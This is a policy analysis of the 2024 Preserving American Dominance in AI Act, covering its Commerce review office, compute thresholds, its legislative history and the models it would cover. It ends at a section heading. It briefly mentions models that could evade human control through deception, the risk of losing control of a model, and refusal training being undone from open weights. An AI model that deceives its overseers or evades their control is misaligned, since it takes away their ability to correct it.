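# The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act and its proposed Commerce Department review of frontier models

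## The bill in outline and the rules in force when it was written

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S. 5616) was a U.S. Senate bill to regulate the release of the most powerful AI models. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office (the Office) in the Department of Commerce, whose head could have forbidden a developer to release a model that still posed serious chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Mitt Romney, Republican of Utah, introduced the bill on December 19, 2024. His co-sponsors were Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, and independent Angus King of Maine. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*,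 2024). It lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Some vocabulary

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the largest models, it is written in powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, but regulators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it.

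A frontier model is one of the most advanced models of its time. The bill defines a "covered" frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations that also meets some further conditions. The sponsors meant this to be a high threshold. Their press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, described frontier models as "still yet to be developed".

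The bill uses the word "deploy" for two ways of releasing a model. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send in questions, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called open release. If something goes wrong, the developer can cut off access to a model on its own machines, but it can't recall published weights because other people already have copies.

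Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people try to find a model's flaws by making it misbehave, before someone hostile finds them. The bill uses the term only for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and cyber risks. The concern in each case is that a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack that they otherwise couldn't.

### One model, from data center to release

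Suppose a company in Texas trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations in its own very large data center. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the company first reports the data center's location and owner to the Office. If a foreign company had rented the same machines, the cloud provider would have had to record the customer's identity and ultimate owner, and to report a customer who might pose a national security risk. During training, the company follows the Office's standards for red-teaming and its cybersecurity standards, which are meant to prevent theft of the weights, and reports how it has applied both. Once the model is ready, the company runs an evaluation designed by the Office, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". The test compares what a person could do toward a CBRN or cyber threat with and without the model. The company submits the results with written notice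 that it wants to release the model. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, the Senate-confirmed official who heads the Office, may then open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it. Reviewers assess the results against a standard rubric and may demand more material. If the Under Secretary finds the safeguards insufficient, he or she may prohibit the release, and must give the company an explanation. If the Under Secretary does not prohibit the release, the company may go ahead with it. A company whose release is prohibited can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. If it knowingly releases the model anyway, the person responsible faces up to ten years in prison. Any breach of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

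So the company tests the model and the government evaluates the results. The sponsors compared this arrangement to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk.

### Federal law in December 2024

Much of what the bill would require already existed in a weaker form. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or showed an intent to do so. A company had to describe its current and planned training activities, say who owned and held the model weights and how it protected them, and report its red-teaming results. Until the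 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, those results were to include any tests on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether the model could copy itself.

The order set provisional thresholds similar to those described above. It required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and on any computing cluster in a single data center able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum, so at an assumed 40 percent, the smallest reportable cluster would need about 29 days to reach the threshold for a reportable model.

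In some respects the order was broader than S. 5616. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. The bill contains neither provision. But the order's reporting provisions gave Commerce no power to delay or refuse a release. If a company's red-teaming went badly, they required it only to report the results.

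Part of the reason is the legal basis. An executive order tells agencies how to use powers that Congress has already granted, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports on models and clusters. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, describes the act as a Cold War–era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. For those rules, Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015.

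Alongside the order, the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. (The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025.) S. 5616 would have kept the institute as an adviser and made the Office the regulator. In December 2024, no statute gave any agency the power to stop the release of a model because of its CBRN or cyber risks.

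The reporting rules lasted 32 days after Romney introduced the bill. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Another order that January, published in the Federal Register (2025), required the president's science, AI and national security advisers to review every regulation, policy and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, brought back some similar tasks. The Congressional Research Service reads it as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licensing.

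A later president can revoke rules made by executive order, a weakness the sponsors seem to have planned for. In April 2024, while the Biden order was still in force, four of them (all but Hassan) wrote a letter asking Congress to consider a "permanent framework" (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill writes the 10^26 threshold into its own definitions, so a president could not have removed it by revoking an order.

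### The sponsors' case

Section 2 of the U.S. Senate bill gives five findings. The first two are general statements that AI could greatly improve American life and that bad actors could misuse it. The third lists the officials and bodies that had warned of AI-enabled weapons, including the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence community, and senior officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Counterterrorism Center. The fourth is that terrorists or hostile states "could one day" use advanced models to cause widespread harm. The findings include no claim that a model had already helped anyone build an AI-enabled weapon. The section then states that the domestic industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries and that new requirements should not shut out new entrants, two aims in slight tension with the rest.

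The bill's fifth finding gives the argument for a new law. It cites a Senate hearing on September 19, 2023, and reports that senators heard there that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to extreme risks from general-purpose frontier models. Hassan chaired the hearing and Romney was the senior Republican. In his prepared remarks, *Opening Statement* (Romney, 2023), Romney asked whether the country should consider licensing the most advanced models, and who should do it. According to the hearing transcript, *Advanced Technology* (U.S. Senate, 2023), he also said he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and doubted that senators could ever understand the technology well enough to draft the safeguards themselves. He said that if he were running a company with this problem, he would put one person in charge and have that person hire the experts. The bill he introduced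 fifteen months later puts an Under Secretary in charge and leaves most of the technical standards for that official to write.

The testimony behind the fifth finding came from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, who had earlier worked on technology at the White House. The senators' letter of April 2024 makes the same claim in nearly the same words, and its footnote names only Alstott. He agreed with Senator Todd Young that some part of government already had authority over most uses of AI, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars. But if somebody were about to release an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, he told the U.S. Senate hearing, "there is no part of government that has clear authorities and responsibility" for dealing with it. The bill's phrase "may lack authorities" is weaker than his wording. He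 named several parts of government that could hold such a power, including Commerce.

Alstott's 2023 written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations, three of which appear in the bill in recognizable form.

| Alstott, September 2023 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Report large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips), secure them, and check customers who run very large computations | Owners report large data centers; chip sellers and cloud providers check foreign customers |
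| Security against theft and leaks for models above 10^26 operations | Cybersecurity standards for developers, with the same threshold |
| Independent assessment before training, during it and before release, with the option of holding a model back | Red-teaming standards during training; a developer-run test before release; power to prohibit release |
| Safe harbor for companies and government to share safety problems | No counterpart |
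| Customer checks by sellers of gene synthesis | No counterpart |
| Screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | No counterpart |

The bill departs furthest from its source in the third row. Alstott modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and he wanted independent assessments that began before the training run, when problems are easier to fix. S. 5616 has the developer test its own model, and the power to prohibit applies only to release.

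The testimony of another witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports the bill. He thought existing regulators could cope with AI built for a single purpose but were poorly suited to general-purpose models, and he considered a new agency, or a new organization within an existing one, worth looking at. The remaining witness, Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted the bill's premise about biology. He said the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low" and other measures probably deserved higher priority. Alstott thought information and expertise had been the last barrier to biological weapons and that AI would keep lowering it. But when Hassan asked him how large the risk was, he could say only that RAND was still running an experiment to find out, comparing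 teams with and without AI.

The hearing did not settle that disagreement, and the bill's findings do not mention Murdick's doubt. His doubt matters because reviewing models is worth much less if the dangerous knowledge is easy to get anyway. The two men agreed on screening synthetic DNA, which would help whichever of them was right about chatbots, but the bill does not provide for it.

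## From the April 2024 framework to the bill, and how it lapsed

The bill's findings do not address Murdick's doubt, but the sponsors had answered a version of it eight months earlier. In their U.S. Senate letter of April 16, 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King conceded that a dedicated person, especially one who knew the field, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried about a single tool that gathered it all and that a non-expert could question in simple language. They cited a researcher who had got a chatbot to produce instructions for a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. He wrote that his first results were widely available online but that further questions produced more precise estimates. The senators' argument answers Murdick only if well-organized information is what would-be attackers lack. The letter gives examples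 of what models can produce, none of which measures how much the output would help an attacker.

The four senators addressed the letter to the leaders of the Senate's bipartisan AI working group: then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The group had spent the past year briefing senators on AI and was preparing a plan for legislation. They attached a two-page proposal, the Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks, which became the basis of S. 5616. A press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, invited the public to comment by May 17.

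### The framework

The framework applied to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. It addressed biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The senators grouped their proposals under three headings, which follow a model from the hardware it needs to its release.

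Under "hardware", the framework would require companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI to report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body. They would also have to identify and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. The senators suggested using the reporting threshold from Executive Order 14110.

Under "development", a company would notify the oversight body about a frontier model before starting to train it. The company would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or early leaks of the model. The senators wrote only that the company "could be required" to report on these measures.

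The third part, "deployment", contained the strongest proposal. A developer would have to undergo an evaluation and get a license before releasing a model. The evaluation would cover only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. Licenses would come in tiers that determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use.

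Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already proposed a federal licensing agency for advanced models in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Under their plan, developers would register with the agency, which could audit their models.

The four senators did not choose an oversight body. They offered four candidates, with a short case for each:

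- An interagency committee modeled on CFIUS could draw on specialists from across the government and keep the agencies coordinated.
- The Department of Commerce already had NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
- The Department of Energy knew high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories and had long experience with classified information.
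- A new agency would suit risks that did not fit neatly into any existing agency's jurisdiction.

Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it to combine AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber security, some of them on loan from other agencies.

### What changed in the bill

By December the outline had become a statute of ten sections, and Hassan had joined the sponsors. The table compares the two texts.

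| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, reviewed regularly | 10^26 operations; Commerce recommends any changes to Congress at least every two years |
| Hardware reports | Sellers and renters report large purchases or heavy use | Owners report the location and ownership of large data centers |
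| Customer checks | All customers of large amounts of computing, foreign ones in particular | Foreign customers only |
| Notice before training | Required | None |
| Duties during development | Safeguards and cybersecurity; reports possible | Red-teaming and cybersecurity standards; reports required |
| Before release | Evaluation and a license | Developer's own evaluation and a notice; the government may prohibit release |
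| Limits on how widely to share | License tiers | None |
| Oversight body | Four candidates | A new office in Commerce, coordinating with eight named agencies |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to ten years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |

The move from a license to a power to prohibit matters most, because it changes what happens when the government does nothing. If the Under Secretary's post is vacant for six months, or the Office has two reviewers and five models waiting, a licensing law keeps the models unreleased until somebody approves them, and the developers bear the burden of the delay. Under the U.S. Senate bill, review is optional and a model can be released unless the government decides to prohibit it, so the public bears the risk of an unreviewed model. Which arrangement is better depends on how often models are dangerous and how well the Office works, and in 2024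 nobody had good evidence on either.

The sponsors explained this change only briefly. In their December press release, issued by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, they listed a "presumption of approval" among the bill's features and said its purpose was to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment. The phrase does not appear in the bill. In the same release, Moran said that the sponsors had written the bill after feedback from "across the tech industry, government and other stakeholders", but he did not say who had asked for what. It is reasonable to infer that companies objected to licensing, since at least one large company was doing so publicly that summer, but no sponsor is on record as saying that this was why the license was dropped.

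The bill may have dropped the tiers only because it dropped the license, which left the government no document to attach conditions to. But the tiers were useful because they would have let the government allow a developer to offer a model from its own machines while refusing to let it publish the weights. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to approve a release with conditions. An official who objected only to open release would probably have had to prohibit the release as proposed, explain why, and wait for the developer to return with a narrower plan. That might work in practice, but it is clumsier than the framework, which provided for this result directly.

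It is harder to explain why the bill dropped the notice before training, and the sponsors gave no reason. Advance notice of a very large model would have given the government time to check the developer's security and prepare for the evaluation. The bill imposes standards during training and counts a person who takes steps to start a training run as a covered developer, but it sets no date for that developer's first report. It lets the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation, so a later rule might have restored something like the notice. The omission made little practical difference at first because Biden's order already required reports on planned training, but Trump revoked that order a month later.

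Two of the additions, radiological weapons and penalties, are easier to understand. The framework had left out radiological weapons even though the senators' own letter used a dirty bomb as an example and Biden's order already grouped radiological risks with chemical, biological and nuclear ones. The sponsors were probably correcting an oversight. A two-page outline can omit penalties, but a statute needs them to enforce its prohibitions. The sponsors didn't explain why they chose prison as well as fines, and that choice is evidence against the idea that industry feedback softened the whole proposal.

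The sponsors did not publish a reason for choosing Commerce either. They probably chose it because developers were already sending their reports there under Biden's order, and because the department included both the AI Safety Institute and the bureau that controlled exports of advanced chips. Romney also preferred to put one person in charge, which suits an Under Secretary better than a committee. The bill keeps part of the committee idea by requiring each of the eight agencies, including the Department of Energy, to lend the Office at least one employee for at least a year.

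The senators wrote in their letter that the framework should be a basis for international coordination on extreme risks, but the bill has no provision for working with other governments.

### Responses to the framework

In May 2024, a month after receiving the letter, Schumer's working group published a policy roadmap that largely sidestepped catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call, the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks once, noting that some participants in a briefing were quite concerned about severe harm and others were more optimistic. The roadmap left legislation to the Senate's committees and their ordinary procedures.

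One public reply to the senators' request for comments came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" and praised its attention to international coordination. Its main objection was that the framework covered only misuse by people and ignored the risk of losing control of the model. The rest of its advice was more technical, and comparing it with the bill is useful because the sponsors had seven months to act on it.

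The framework left unclear who would evaluate models before release. MIRI wanted outside audits of both safety and security, arguing that companies should not grade "their own homework". The bill instead has the developer run the test. The Office may demand further material and may set up ways to verify a company's cybersecurity, but the bill does not require an outside audit.

MIRI also warned that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. It cited research that found the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model of April 2024 with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations by April 2026, well below the threshold. MIRI therefore wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. Under the bill, Commerce can only recommend a change, which Congress must then pass. This protects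 the threshold from a later president, but it also prevents the Office from lowering it as training requires less compute.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but MIRI pointed out that anyone with the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. Its last piece of advice was therefore that evaluators should treat a model as though it had no such training if the developer plans to publish the weights. This is a strong argument for the license tiers, which tied permission to how a developer would share a model. The bill dropped the tiers and does not specify how the evaluation should treat a model whose weights will be public. The Under Secretary could have written MIRI's rule into the evaluation, but the bill would not have required it.

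IBM made the clearest case against licensing. Its executives opposed federal licensing and oversight of advanced models in general, without singling out the framework. In the weeks after the roadmap came out, up to 100 of them traveled to Washington to lobby on AI. Chris Padilla, vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told reporters that the government should instead hold developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause. He also argued that open models are safer because a large community of outside developers can find dangers that a single company checking its own model would miss. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had said at one of Schumer's briefings that she did not think AI was an existential risk.

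Montgomery's point has limited force against the framework, which deals with weapons and cyberattacks and doesn't depend on a belief that AI could wipe out humanity. Liability is a more serious alternative, because it gives every developer a reason to be careful and needs no new agency. But courts award damages only after an attack, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. In a report that Roll Call quotes, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI advances faster than Congress can legislate and that models spread quickly, so a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late.

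Padilla's argument about open models works better for ordinary software than for weapons risks. He compared IBM's approach to the Linux operating system, where someone who finds a flaw can publish a fix and careful users install it. But a fix doesn't help if the person running the model wants the dangerous output. The framework had already left room for open release of low-risk models.

### Responses to the bill

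The bill's first public supporters were advocacy groups that already wanted Congress to act on catastrophic AI risk. In Chris MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Brad Carson, president of the emerging-technology advocacy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a major step forward and a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". He said Congress couldn't put the problem off until the last minute, as it does with government funding bills. A day after the bill's introduction, the Center for AI Policy published *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), in which its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, strongly commended the bill.

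Some of this praise was for provisions the bill did not contain. MacKenzie described protection against "misuse and misalignment" (misalignment is when a model pursues aims its makers did not intend), but the bill covers only CBRN and cyber risks. MIRI's chief complaint about the framework had been this same narrow scope. MacKenzie also wrote that the Office would evaluate and test models, but the bill leaves the testing to developers.

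The sponsors' summary made the bill sound gentler than it was. Their release said the bill would "help" developers identify best practices for red-teaming. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* followed that description, reporting that the Office would offer developers assistance and that the whole measure was aimed at assisting them. The bill does allow NIST to provide technical assistance, but its red-teaming standards are compulsory, and a developer that ignored them would face the daily fine.

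Few critics have addressed S. 5616 by name, and no trade association, think tank or civil-liberties group seems to have published a detailed case against it. This is probably because a bill introduced in the last days of a Congress has little chance of becoming law. The lack of criticism is therefore poor evidence that industry accepted the bill, and no major developer seems to have publicly endorsed it.

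The best available criticism addresses this type of bill in general. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large AI developers as companies. They reject the two usual approaches, which are to regulate particular models, as S. 5616 does, or to regulate only how people use them. Supporters of the second approach favor it because it lets developers experiment without licenses or extensive technical standards. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

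Their proposal fits some parts of the bill better than others. Protecting model weights from theft is a job for the whole company, so it makes little sense for that duty to begin when one model passes 10^26 operations. But a government that wants to keep one dangerous model off the market has to make a decision about that model, however it chooses which companies to supervise. A defender of the bill could therefore accept much of the argument and still want the government to have the power to prohibit releases.

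### How the bill lapsed

In mid-2024, Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to become law that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. He introduced the bill six weeks after the election. It lapsed fifteen days later, when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and Romney, who had not sought re-election, left the Senate. To revive the bill, supporters would have to reintroduce it in a new Congress.

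The bill had only fifteen days, over the holidays, and no realistic chance of a hearing or of passage through both chambers. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists its introduction as the only action taken (*Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, 2024). The Commerce Committee held no hearing on the bill, and neither the committee nor the full Senate voted on it.

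The sponsors must have known this when they introduced it. In the December release, Romney said he hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion" on what Congress and the incoming administration should do. He had said almost the same thing about the framework in April, without mentioning a new administration. He also described the danger more narrowly in December, citing only risks to national security, whereas in April, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed, he spoke of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large". He may have been trying to get the new administration's attention, though he did not say so.

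Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all stayed in the Senate and could have brought the bill back. Moran was the obvious candidate after Republicans took control of the chamber in January 2025, since he was the only Republican sponsor left. As of October 2026, none of the four appears to have reintroduced it. Their colleagues have kept introducing AI bills on other subjects. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill against digital impersonation, and a tracker from the American Action Forum, a policy institute, lists one under which companies would voluntarily share data on AI and their workforces with the Department of Labor.

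## Which models, risks and releases the bill covers

Anyone who revives S. 5616 will have to decide whether to keep its definitions. These matter as much as the Office's proposed powers, because a developer whose model falls outside the definitions would have no obligations to the Office, however dangerous the model is.

### What makes a model "covered"

Section 3(3) of the U.S. Senate bill sets three conditions, and a model must meet all of them:

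- Its developer trained it with a "total quantity of compute power" above 10^26 operations.
- It is either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs relating to" biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- It is "accessible to users in the United States".

Whether the bill covers a model depends mostly on how much compute was used to train it. (Data centers have a separate threshold, in operations per second.) The model must also be general-purpose or designed for one of the listed subjects, but this condition excludes very few models, since the largest language models are all general-purpose. The clearest example of a model it would exclude is a video generator. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training, thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably used more than 10^25 operations. A successor trained with more than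 ten times Sora's compute could pass the compute threshold, but the bill would not cover it because it would not meet the purpose condition.

The condition about access causes more trouble, because a model in training has no users outside the company building it. If "users" means customers, the model isn't covered until its release, and the bill's duties during training would apply to no models. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by counting employees as users, because the bill elsewhere treats anyone who takes steps to start a training run as the developer of a covered model. But a company facing a fine of up to $1 million a day could still argue that its model wasn't covered. Changing "is accessible" to "is or will be accessible" would make clear that the bill covers models before release.

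The same condition exempts an American company that offers a model only to customers abroad. It also brings in foreign developers, because the bill's definition of a developer has no nationality requirement. A Chinese company that published the weights of a large enough model would be covered as soon as Americans could download it, although Commerce would probably struggle to collect the fine.

### Counting the operations

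A developer can estimate training compute with the formula C = 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (individual weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. The model first multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

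A model with one trillion active parameters uses 6 × 10^12 operations per training token and crosses the bill's threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. Smaller models need more data to cross it. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations implies that Meta trained it on about 16 trillion.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, a design called mixture of experts, so two models with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same text, can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). The Decoder reports that DeepSeek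 trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under a tenth of the threshold. To cross it, DeepSeek would have needed about 340 trillion tokens. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the threshold.

The formula describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. Developers then use additional compute for post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The bill's word "total" suggests that every stage counts. Including post-training once made almost no difference, because until recently most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

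The bill doesn't specify how to treat indirect compute. For example, Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote practice problems for it. Abandoned runs and preliminary experiments raise similar questions. Epoch counts only the final training run, but a developer's lawyers and the Office could each defend a different total. The bill doesn't require counting rules, though the Under Secretary might be able to write them under a general power to issue regulations.

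### Which models have crossed the line

When Romney introduced the bill, no publicly known model is thought to have exceeded 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to do so was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months later, in February 2025. The table gives Epoch's estimates for some well-known models, along with the calculation above for DeepSeek.

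| Model | Estimated operations | Multiple of the bill's threshold | Quality of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 | No rating given |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 | Low precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 0.52 | High precision, but made during training |
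| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 | Low precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 | Low precision |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 1 × 10^25 | 0.1 | Formula, pre-training only |

Only the two Grok models are clearly above the bill's compute threshold. Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, so that model could be on either side. Developers rarely publish the figure. Epoch calculates it from a model's size and data, or from the hardware and training time, when it knows them. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried that method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put GPT-4.5 on either side of the threshold. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on how long they run for each answer. Of the 33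 models it lists at 10^25 operations or more, eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Less is known about the models of 2026. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the top three on its index of general capability, but there seems to be no reliable public estimate of the compute used to train any of them. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run. It also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run grew at that rate after Grok 4, it would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026, 25 times the threshold. The leading closed models of 2026 are therefore probably covered, but this is an inference from a trend that individual models have broken before.

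Outsiders' ignorance of the totals would matter less under the bill, because developers know their own. But the Office would first need developers to report them, and the sponsors had dropped the framework's requirement that developers give notice before training.

The number of covered models would have grown quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for those dates were about 10 and 61 in a conservative scenario, and about 80 and 528 in an aggressive one. These figures count each large training run once, even if the developer later makes several versions from it, so a law that counted versions separately would cover more models.

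### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. This is true on average, but the exceptions have become more important since 2024.

GPT-5 is the best-documented example. It was a new state-of-the-art model when OpenAI released it in August 2025, yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model to reason. Epoch roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance. If the table's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 operations, and OpenAI could have released its best model without telling the Office. That figure is in some doubt because Epoch's article also puts GPT-4.5's training cost only slightly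 below Grok 4's $500 million, which suggests that GPT-4.5 used more compute than the table shows.

Epoch wrote that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. Some of the biggest models also performed worse than their size suggested. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. On this evidence, a law with the bill's threshold would have missed most of the best models released before the fall of 2025, not just GPT-5.

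Epoch expects this to be temporary. Expanding post-training took little extra compute because it started from such a small base. Once post-training takes up a large share of the compute budget, a developer that wants to triple it must nearly triple total training compute, and the best models should again be among the largest. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this yet.

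Developers can also get more from a small model by increasing inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. They can have the model write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. The paper adds that extra inference stops helping past a certain point, so a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. But developers are raising that limit quickly.

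As a fix, the paper suggests covering every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, as well as those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference would get the same score. Such a score is hard to calculate before release because a developer knows its training compute by then, but customers may decide afterward how much inference to buy. Other governments haven't solved this either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing compute thresholds and found that all of them depend on training and none creates an obligation tied to inference.

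Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the bill counts only the small model's own training, a company could distill a covered model into one that the Office cannot review. If it counts the large model's training too, thousands of small models might be covered.

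Specialized biology models are another gap. The bill explicitly mentions biology, but it covers only biology models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed biology models above even 10^25 and found none. As far as anyone outside the developers knows, this part of the definition would have covered no models. Biden's order avoided this problem by setting a much lower threshold for biology models.

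This also limits what the Office could achieve by prohibiting a release. Epoch's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected any frontier capability to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. If trailing developers stay below 10^26 operations, as DeepSeek apparently did, the Office can delay a capability's spread by some months but can't stop it. The delay could still be useful for cyber risks, because defenders could use it to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

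### The case for counting compute anyway

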